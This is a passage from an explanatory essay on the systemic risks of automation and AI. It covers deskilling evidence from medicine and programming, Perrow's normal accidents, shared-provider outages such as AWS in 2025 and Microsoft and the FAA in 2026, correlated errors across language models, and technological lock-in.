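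It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, since it did not improve their results, and so were not at risk of losing skill. The evidence on inexperienced doctors is weak too, because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and learning on the job could have hidden some loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six doctors, even found that training with AI improved their later colonoscopies.

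Overall, the Polish result is a reason to monitor doctors' unaided performance, but not good evidence that AI permanently damages it.

Even if the Polish estimate is right, AI could improve detection overall. If AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points in examinations that used it and lowered it by 6 points in those that didn't, a clinic would detect more overall by using AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. This calculation is rough, because the figures come from different places and some studies of everyday practice have found no benefit from AI. But it suggests how reliance could turn into dependence. If doctors perform worse without the tool, the sensible response is to use it every time, which leaves them no practice in working without it.

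### Learning to program with AI

Doctors with decades of experience can lose skills they already have, but Bainbridge worried that later generations might never acquire them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers, who each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code). Half of them could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

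The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is still substantial. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. The largest difference was in debugging, the ability to find and explain errors. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into and had to fix more errors.

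How people used the assistant seemed to make a big difference. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six patterns of use among those who had it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
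| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Two people are far too few to show that the last method is best. The programmers also chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. Still, the table gives some reason to think people can learn while using AI if they use it to understand their work.

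The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether the AI group would have caught up later. It does suggest that people find AI hard to give up. In an early pilot, 35 per cent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which had stricter warnings, 25 per cent of participants still broke the rule.

Later research suggests something similar. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which can do longer programming tasks, improve productivity but harm understanding. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with optional help, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round, and people asked more often when help cost them less. Because people chose whether to ask, the help may not have caused all of the difference.

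*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a much larger study, found more mixed results. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern in their practice records that it associates with AI use. The pattern was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those on the rosters of two leading programming competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, a stronger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. The study suggests that successful competitors use AI to supplement their practice, while others use it to replace practice.

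Long-term effects remain uncertain. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that experiments measuring what people learn have had at most about a thousand participants, while datasets of AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning. The evidence that AI can slow learning is better than the evidence that it erodes established skills, but the evidence on learning comes mostly from short tasks.

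### Whether people are the weak part

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue that designers never fully foresee the conditions in which people will use a system, so it works only because people adapt. For example, when hospitals introduced a new monitoring system for heart operations, staff had to rearrange its display before each operation to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker therefore criticise the view that automation turns people into unreliable components that need more training, a kind of thinking they find throughout the engineering of work.

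On this view, a company could train people to follow standard procedures perfectly and still lose the ability it most needs, handling situations the procedures don't cover. This supports Bainbridge, who thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. But Hollnagel and Dekker say much less about when variation is harmful. Variation can help, as when a nurse adapts a bad display, or do harm, as when a doctor searches the bowel less carefully on a busy afternoon.

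Their discussion of the Boeing 737 MAX counts more strongly against a simple version of P3. In two fatal crashes, software forced the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had insisted that pilots who already flew earlier 737s needed no extra training. Nobody had told the pilots that the software existed, so they could not have forgotten how to deal with it. Blaming every failed takeover on lost skill would excuse manufacturers who withhold information people need.

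### Skills people can afford to lose

Most drivers could not start an engine with a hand crank, but this does them no harm because they never need to. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their programming quiz partly because they expect remembering the exact form of a command to matter less as people use AI more. They expect understanding code and finding errors to still matter.

The benefits of some automation would justify a considerable loss of skill. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and cut the image-reading workload by 44 per cent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. Radiologists who read fewer images may get less practice, but if a health service rejected the system for that reason, it would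 find fewer cancers today.

Aviation's safety record is similarly reassuring. Commercial flying became much safer during the decades when automation took over more of the pilot's work. Better engines, navigation and training also contributed, so not all of the improvement can be credited to automation, but its size suggests that deskilling probably has not cancelled out the benefits. Endsley cites a study that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013, fewer than one a year, in which pilots had serious trouble understanding or working with the automation. That count does not include the accidents that automation prevented.

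A machine may eventually be so good that human intervention makes things worse. In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Written cases are easier for a language model than real patients, who have to be examined and may leave things out. Even so, the result weakens the argument for preserving a skill just so that people can overrule the machine, though not the argument for preserving it in case the machine stops.

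### When lost skill is dangerous

How much manual skill operators need depends largely on how quickly a failure develops and whether the process can safely stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A faulty packaging machine, for example, can stand idle until a technician arrives, so its operator does not need to be able to pack boxes at full speed. Pilots do need to be able to take over, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

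If a failure becomes critical within a few seconds, as it could in some nuclear reactors, even a skilled person cannot work out what is happening in time. Bainbridge argues that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. If people have days, they can consult manuals, call in experts and relearn some of what they have forgotten. Lost skill is most dangerous between these extremes, when a person has minutes to act and cannot stop the process, as on Air France 447.

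Bainbridge says that automatic systems should fail obviously, because a gradual decline is hard to notice. Loss of skill can help such a failure persist while the system keeps running. A benefits officer who has never calculated a payment by hand may not notice that the software is calculating it wrongly, and a programmer who cannot debug may approve faulty code.

People may not realise that they are less prepared. Endsley cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46 per cent thought the car's autopilot improved their awareness of their surroundings, while 45 per cent said they had become more complacent. Organisations therefore need to test how people perform without the system, as well as asking them whether they could cope.

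Regular practice can preserve a skill even if the machine does most of the work. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, use a simulator. Nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault, so she recommends that people also practise general ways of solving problems. Some operators will practise without encouragement. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual.

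## How one fault spreads through shared systems

When a hospital's computers stop, practised staff can keep it running for a while and send some patients to nearby hospitals. They can't send patients elsewhere if the same fault has stopped those hospitals too. This is the worry behind P4, the premise that shared systems make failures coincide. How much it matters depends on how far faults spread and how quickly people can stop them. Sociologists began to study these questions closely after a nuclear accident.

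### Perrow's normal accidents

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. Other readings suggested the reactor held too much water, so they cut the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

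The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain kinds of system will eventually produce accidents like this one, however careful their operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they happen often. In this accident, each fault was minor on its own, but together they caused damage in a way that no designer had foreseen and the operators could not work out in time.

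Perrow's theory depends on two properties. Interactions are complex when parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see, for instance when one pump serves two unrelated functions. Coupling is tight when each step immediately follows the last, in a fixed order, with little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, whereas a university is complex but so loosely coupled that a problem in the physics department rarely stops anyone teaching history. Perrow expected normal accidents in systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants. He also thought such systems were nearly impossible to manage well, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires drilled responses under central control.

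Safeguards are part of the problem because each one is another component that can interact with the rest. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi reactor near Detroit, whose builders added metal plates late in the design as extra protection against a meltdown. In 1966 a plate broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, causing some of the fuel to melt.

### Organisations that rarely fail

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, researchers at Berkeley, studied organisations that should fail often under Perrow's theory but rarely do, including American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. On a carrier, jets land on a short, moving deck, often at night, and much of the crew is young and new to the job. The researchers found that several people watched each landing and that even junior sailors could call it off. In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most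 about the problem, then returned to the senior officers. If the researchers are right, one organisation can both improvise and follow set procedures, at different times.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using near misses with American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. But Perrow's theory is hard to test because he gave no scale for complexity or coupling, and anyone who looks for them after an accident will find plenty of both. The theory works better as a guide to what to look for in a chain of events than as a prediction.

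The carrier research is limited in a different way, because it describes crews that can rehearse the same landing thousands of times, on one ship and under one command. A hospital that rents its software from a cloud company, which runs computers for other organisations over the internet, can't rehearse the company's recovery from a failure or inspect its code.

### Ten hospitals and one provider

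Suppose two regions each have ten hospitals, and each hospital's records system has a 1 per cent chance of being down on any given day. In the first region, the hospitals run separate systems that fail independently. In the second, they all use the same provider, so their systems fail together.

| | Separate systems | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of hospitals down | 0.1 | 0.1 |
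| Chance that at least one is down | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 1% |

Total downtime is the same in both regions, so that figure alone does not show how differently outages affect them. With separate systems, at least one hospital is down on about 35 days a year, but it is nearly always just one, and the other nine can help. With a shared provider, outages occur on only three or four days a year, but all ten hospitals go down together and none can help the others.

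The figure of 10<sup>−20</sup> is unrealistic, because real hospitals always share something, such as a power grid. Suppose that nine-tenths of each hospital's risk comes from its own equipment and only a tenth, or 0.1 percentage points, from a component that all ten use. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.1 per cent, which is 10<sup>17</sup> times the figure for fully separate systems. Buying from ten suppliers therefore gives little protection against a joint failure if all ten rent the same data centre. Experts in Daily Sabah also warn that backups and alternative suppliers may have the same underlying vulnerabilities.

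Sharing can still be better, because a large provider may be more reliable than ten small computer departments. If the provider fails on only 0.1 per cent of days, total downtime falls by nine-tenths. The hospitals should then share unless a simultaneous outage does more than ten times as much harm per hospital as an isolated one. That seems unlikely for billing but is quite possible for emergency care.

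### When different organisations use similar models

Organisations can also fail together because their programs make the same mistakes. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement it replaces and never breaks down.

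In an invented example, two employers each want to hire one of the same three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. They choose in random order. A manager ranks the outstanding applicant first 50 per cent of the time, and a commercial ranking program does so 60 per cent of the time. When either fails to rank her first, she is equally likely to come second or third.

If both employers buy the program, they hire its first and second choices. One of them therefore hires her unless the program ranks her third, which happens 20 per cent of the time, so their combined chance is 80 per cent. If both rely on managers, the first hires her 50 per cent of the time. When the first manager misses her, the second assesses the two remaining applicants afresh and picks her 62.5 per cent of the time, which adds 31.25 percentage points. The combined chance is then about 81 per cent, slightly better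 than with the program. The table gives the chance that a single employer hires her.

| | Other employer uses a manager | Other employer uses the program |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a manager | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Uses the program | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Each employer does better with the program, whatever the other does. So both buy it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This is a small example of C1, in which reasonable choices lead to a worse result that nobody chose. But a program that ranked her first more than 62.5 per cent of the time would benefit both employers even if they shared it.

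Buying different programs might not prevent a shared failure if the programs make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar errors, and so did larger, more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, also found that errors grew more alike as models improved, which makes it less reliable to use one model to check another.

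These studies covered models from 2025 or earlier and mostly examined their answers to test questions. They are good evidence that models share blind spots, but weak evidence about how often systems in use fail the same people.

Programs that react to one another can also fail together, even if each works as its owner intended. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores this with scenarios. In one, AI trading agents on an electricity market follow one another and make prices unstable. Much simpler programs have already done something similar on a real market.

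### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. The standard account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares. It begins with a mutual fund company that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The sale was meant to protect the company against a fall in shares it already held.

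The company left the selling to a program that kept its sales at 9 per cent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose own programs buy and resell very quickly. According to Kyle's *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, these traders first slowed the fall by buying, then made it worse by selling what they had bought.

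Soon these firms were mostly trading with one another. According to the report's figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds just after 2.45 p.m., nearly half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Kyle points out that this reselling made the mutual fund's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 900 in the next. If reselling pushed that to 50,000, it would sell 4,500, even though no new investor wanted to keep them. In the same 15 seconds the price fell by another 1.7 per cent, and orders to buy shrank to $58 million, from $6 billion that morning.

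The program used trading volume as a proxy for the market's ability to absorb sales. *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints the official report's lessons, including a warning that high volume in volatile markets is not a reliable sign that the market can absorb sales.

A safeguard at the Chicago exchange then halted trading in the contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to recover. The systems were so tightly coupled that a five-second pause made a difference. But the report may not have identified every cause. In 2015 American authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud. Economists still dispute how much his orders contributed.

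### The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, programs around the world could no longer find DynamoDB, a database service that Amazon's cloud company, AWS, runs in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the problem to the software that kept the service's addresses up to date.

Programs reach DynamoDB by name, and the domain name system (DNS) translates that name into the numerical addresses of working machines. The set of working machines changes, so a program called the Planner regularly makes a new list of addresses. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the latest list into effect. AWS runs three so that the work continues if one fails, but that night two of them interfered with each other.

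1. One Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in force, and then ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer lists. A second Enactor put one of these into force and began to delete the old ones.
3. The first Enactor finally applied its own list, by then very old, over the newer one. Its check was out of date.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old list, although it was now in force. DynamoDB was left without any addresses, and no Enactor could make further changes.

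Each program followed its instructions, and the fault lay in an order of events nobody had planned for. This closely fits Perrow's idea of complex interaction, including his point about safeguards, because the collision could not have happened with only one Enactor.

Engineers found the cause within an hour and restored the addresses by hand at 2.25 a.m., but the disruption continued for another 12 hours. The software that manages AWS's physical servers holds a temporary lease on each one and needs DynamoDB to renew it. Many leases had expired during the night. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many that they expired again before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers tried several remedies before they slowed incoming requests and restarted machines in stages.

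New servers then started faster than the network could connect them. Automatic health checks registered the delay as a fault and took working equipment out of service until engineers stopped the automatic removals at 9.36 a.m.

Customers discovered dependencies they probably had not known about. Redshift, a data service, turned away some users in every part of the world because it looked up their details through Virginia. For the first three hours, customers could not report problems. AWS's support centre had moved to another region as planned, but an account system there sent invalid responses that locked out legitimate users. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours.

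Servers that were already running kept running, and customers who kept copies of their databases in other regions could still use them. AWS wrote this account of its own mistake, so it may leave things out, but it includes a good deal that is embarrassing to the company.

### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, many users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. In its post-incident report, Microsoft (2026) blames a hidden defect in its gateway servers, which receive users' requests and pass them on.

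The defect came from a fix that Microsoft had begun installing in July. It caused no trouble for over three months. Tests had missed it because they ran on less powerful machines, where its effects were milder. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Microsoft Teams moved to the gateway that also served Exchange Online. Nearly 14 per cent of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, servers began to seize up.

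The system then sent the failed servers' users to servers that still worked. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying this is "normally what makes the service resilient". This time it spread the failure, because each remaining server had to take on more work. If a tenth of a group of equal servers stop, each of the others gets about 11 per cent more work, but if 80 per cent stop, each gets five times its usual share. In under two hours, more than 80 per cent of the gateway's servers had stopped responding, though El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, which summarises the final report, gives that figure for North America only.

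Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that they did not work because of a separate issue, which Lamanna did not explain. Microsoft also took about three hours to establish that it was short of servers rather than facing a surge in traffic. Repaired servers seized up again as soon as the waiting requests reached them. Microsoft's tools for undoing recent changes did not help with one that was months old, so engineers had to write a new update and install it on one group of servers after another.

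The outage affected organisations with no obvious connection to Microsoft's gateway. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that some British police forces had trouble with email and online crime reports, and that AI assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic could not reliably reach users' Microsoft accounts. The police asked people with urgent concerns to phone.

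### The grounding of American flights

The following afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States for almost five hours. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, explained the cause to Congress on 1 December, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a communications site in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. The installation sent a flood of traffic down the backup copper line. Older equipment elsewhere on the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, which affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres.

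As in the other two outages, the fault spread through a backup. The details remain in dispute. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to change the software, but Hewlett Packard Enterprise says it received no such request. The transportation secretary has asked for an independent investigation.

About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* describes how controllers brought them down safely using the radio and radar links that still worked. The stop was a sensible safeguard, since an aircraft on the ground can wait, but the disruption contributed to more than 18,000 cancellations over three days and affected over 1.5 million passengers.

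### Whether hurried repairs caused the cluster

More outages followed within days at United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. Officials and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Many people soon came to think that organisations were breaking their own systems in a rush to fix security flaws that AI had found.

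IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* describes how organisations hurried on 21 October to fix flaws that researchers had found, with the help of AI, in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The American cybersecurity agency told them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline. In an opinion piece, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026), former Pentagon official Brett Goldstein writes that he used to let other organisations try a new fix first, in case it broke something. Waiting has become dangerous because attackers may now exploit a flaw within days. There are also far more fixes to install, and Goldstein counts nearly 1,100 flaws that Microsoft repaired that month alone. If each fix had a one in a thousand chance of breaking something, an organisation that installed 100 of them would have about a 10 per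 cent chance of at least one failure, and one that installed 1,100 would have about a 67 per cent chance.

Whether this caused the November outages is less clear. The table compares the explanations that each organisation gave with the evidence of a link to AI-found flaws. Most of them come from an Associated Press article, Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*

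| Organisation | Cause it gave | Evidence of a link to AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Hidden defect in a fix from July | None public; the company ruled out AI tools as a cause |
| FAA | Faulty router installation | None; officials found no sign of AI involvement |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug | None public |
| Apple | Internal update | None public |
| NSA | Scheduled routine maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed fixes for the PHP flaws |

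The evidence is strongest for the NSA, because the director, Jay Clayton, said publicly that some systems had not come back up after staff installed the fixes. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related security updates for recent banking glitches. Moynihan is well placed to know, but he has a reason to prefer this explanation, which presents outages as a side effect of protecting customers.

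Much of the remaining support comes from one newspaper, the Washington Sun, which reported that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress about the problem. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) both repeat that report, so neither independently confirms it. Tangermann quotes an unnamed congressional official who said organisations were pushing through "more than the system was designed for".

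Hurried repairs of flaws found by AI therefore probably caused some of the smaller outages, but nobody has shown that they caused the two largest. The FAA was replacing old copper lines. Microsoft's fix dates from July, well before the PHP alert, and the company did not tell the Associated Press what the fix was for. If it turns out to have repaired a flaw found by AI, the case for this explanation will look stronger.

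The outages may instead have clustered by chance. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, cites the writer John Herrman's view that the cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence", though he expects outages to become routine. How plausible this is depends on how common such outages usually are. If they happen independently and average two a week, a week with seven or more would occur by chance in about one year in five. If they average one a week, it would occur in fewer than one year in two hundred. Both averages are guesses, and reporters pay more attention to small outages after a big one, which makes a cluster look denser than it is.

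### Failures of systems with sensible goals

All these cases support P4. A fault in one place stopped work in many others because organisations depended on the same service, and because automatic responses spread the fault before anyone understood it. The flight grounding comes closest to a systemic failure, since it stopped departures nationwide.

The cases give almost no support to P1. AWS's software was meant to keep addresses current and Microsoft's to keep users connected, which is what their customers wanted, so better goals would not have prevented either outage. The Flash Crash is a partial exception because a bad proxy for liquidity made it worse, although the program still followed its owner's instructions. AI played no known part in the three largest outages, so citing them as evidence that AI pursues the wrong goals applies them to the wrong premise.

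They also don't meet C1, because service came back. The Flash Crash lasted minutes, the stop on departures almost five hours, the AWS disruption about fifteen hours for most services, and the email outage about a day. Robodebt ran for more than four years. People notice immediately when email stops, and the provider loses money and reputation until it restores service. Nobody had an interest in keeping these faults, whereas the Australian government had an interest in keeping Robodebt's savings.

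Sharing a system can even speed up repair, since one team at AWS fixed the problem for thousands of customers. But in July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and technicians had to repair many of them one at a time.

A short outage can also do lasting harm if it stops a critical service. An hour without ambulance dispatch, for example, could kill people. The quick recoveries relied on fallbacks that will weaken if P3 is correct, such as telephones, spare radio links and engineers who could improvise when automatic recovery failed.

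The shared errors of similar AI models may matter more than any of these outages, because they can continue while every system appears to work. If the same program turns down an applicant at twenty companies, the applicant sees only twenty ordinary rejections, and each company sees a program that is working normally.

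## Why societies keep systems that serve them badly

A company that finds its hiring program rejecting good applicants can, in principle, buy a different one. P5 is the premise that leaving a system becomes more costly over time. Economists have the most developed theory of how this happens, but they based it mainly on studies of typewriters and railways, long before employers screened applicants by computer.

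### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist Brian Arthur studied what happens when two new technologies compete to replace an old one and each becomes more useful as more people adopt it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. The drivers don't care which side they use, but once many more of them use one side than the other, every driver has a strong reason to use that side too.

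His main model, which he published in a journal in 1989, adds people with different tastes. Adopters come in two types, R and S, in equal numbers. Type R naturally prefers technology A and type S prefers B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it. For someone of type S, A is worth *a* + *s* × *n*<sub>A</sub> and B is worth *b* + *s* × *n*<sub>B</sub>. Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, *s* is the benefit that each earlier user adds, and *b* is larger than *a*. Type S therefore chooses A when

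*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

Suppose type S prefers B by 10 units and gains 0.5 units for each earlier user of the system it chooses. Once A leads by more than 10 / 0.5 = 20 users, type S chooses A too. Type R already prefers A, so everyone who arrives from then on chooses A and its lead keeps growing. If type R prefers A just as strongly, B can win in the same way.

Until one technology gets that far ahead, A's lead changes as if by coin toss, rising by one when an R arrives and falling by one when an S arrives. One technology eventually leads by 21, after an average of 21 × 21 = 441 adopters, and each is equally likely to get there first. If type R preferred A by 20 units instead of 10, B would need a lead of 41 to attract R adopters, and A would win about two times in three. Someone who knew every preference could calculate these odds but not predict the winner,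 because the outcome depends on the order in which people happen to arrive.

Technologies that become more expensive as they spread do not behave like this. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites run out and later users turn to something else. He also notes that two technologies may share a market if the benefits of extra users level off. His model covers only people's initial choice of a technology, which they cannot change later, so it does not directly show how hard it would be to leave.

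### How the worse technology can win

Neither technology in this example is better overall, since A suits half the adopters and B suits the other half. In the survey *Path Dependence*, Puffert explains that Arthur used different numbers to show how a market could settle on the worse option. In this second example, all adopters have the same tastes. A is worth 10 units to its first user and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3.

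| Earlier users of that technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Value of B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because it gives 10 units and B gives 4. That choice raises A to 10.1 and leaves B at 4, so the second adopter also chooses A, as does everyone after that. The first hundred adopters get 1,495 units in total, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B. Each of them made the best choice available, and together they produced the kind of result described in C1.

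These numbers can also be used to estimate the cost of delay. A government could pay each new adopter just enough to choose B. If it starts on the first day, B becomes as attractive as an unused A after 20 adopters, and the payments total about 63 units. If it waits until 100 people have adopted A, it has to subsidise 54 adopters at a total cost of about 435 units, roughly seven times as much. Arthur warns that small payments will not revive the technology that has fallen behind, while large ones may drive the leader out altogether.

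By then, switching may not even be worthwhile. The next 160 adopters would do better as a group by staying with A, so switching to B brings a net benefit only if many more adopters are still to come.

### The dispute over QWERTY

Arthur's best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes chose this layout in 1873 so that the bars of his typewriter would jam less often. Later typewriters did not have this problem, but the layout stayed. The economic historian Paul David argued that early touch-typing courses happened to teach QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines to suit the typists, and new typists learned QWERTY to suit the offices. Arthur repeated a report that the Dvorak keyboard, from 1932, was 35 per cent faster.

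In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the dramatic claims for Dvorak came from dubious tests, and cited other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman has since estimated it at about 10 per cent. Either way, retraining typists would probably cost more than it gained.

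In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis extended this into an objection to the theory. If B is really better, somebody can usually make money by getting people to use it. In the example above, B's owner could spend the 63 units on discounts for early users and recover them later from users who are better off by several hundred. If no such bargain is possible because switching costs more than it gains, they argued, staying put is the efficient choice. A bad outcome would count against markets only if people could profitably fix it and did not, and Liebowitz and Margolis knew of no proven case.

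The main reply is that this argument assumes too much foresight. David had already pointed out that people may settle on a technology before anyone knows how the alternatives would turn out. B's owner will not spend 63 units on a technology that appears to be worth 4. Puffert adds that David and Arthur never claimed that most bad outcomes were easy to fix, so the two sides were partly arguing about different things.

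The objection weakens loose claims about lock-in, because the most famous example turns out to be a mild inconvenience. But the comparison in C1 includes arrangements that people could have chosen earlier, and a society may be right not to leave a bad system now yet still be worse off for having adopted it. The market argument also assumes that the people who suffer from a technology are the ones who choose it. A typist who hates her keyboard can buy another, but a benefit claimant cannot take her claim to a different computer system, so no rival supplier earns anything by treating her better.

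### Britain's coal wagons

Puffert also describes a more convincing case of costly lock-in, the small coal wagons that ran on British railways until the mid-twentieth century. Collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, and the railways pulled them. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking the small wagons in 1915. The historian Peter Scott later estimated that large modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent.

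The railways had two reasons not to replace the old wagons. They would save little until they had replaced a large share of them, so gradual change did not pay. The law also required them to carry the old wagons at fixed rates or pay the owners heavy compensation. Those rules had made sense in the nineteenth century, when they protected wagon owners from the railways. Britain solved the problem quickly once it had nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War.

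Another historian, Van Vleck, had defended the small wagons because they allowed small deliveries, but Scott found that few customers benefited. Nobody seems to have worked out whether changing the law earlier would have been worth the trouble, so Liebowitz and Margolis could still decline to call the case a proven failure. Even so, although the faults of its expensive, badly maintained equipment were publicly known, an industry kept using it for decades, largely because of who owned what.

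Lock-in can also outlast all of the original equipment. The most common railway gauge comes from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle. None of the first track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge persists because new track and new trains have to fit what is already there. An organisation that replaces its software one program at a time faces the same constraint, because each new program has to work with all the old ones.

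Societies can still change such systems. North America had six widely used railway gauges in the 1870s and settled on one fairly soon after long-distance traffic grew, partly because independent railways cooperated. Spain has balked at converting its own gauge, which would cost an estimated $5 billion. Whether people switch depends partly on the cost, how much they would gain, and whether they can agree to switch together.

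### Collingridge's dilemma

The subsidy example suggests acting early, when change is cheap, but nobody knows at the start that B will overtake A. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its harms. By the time they know the harms, so much else has been built around it that change is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car. An early British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads.

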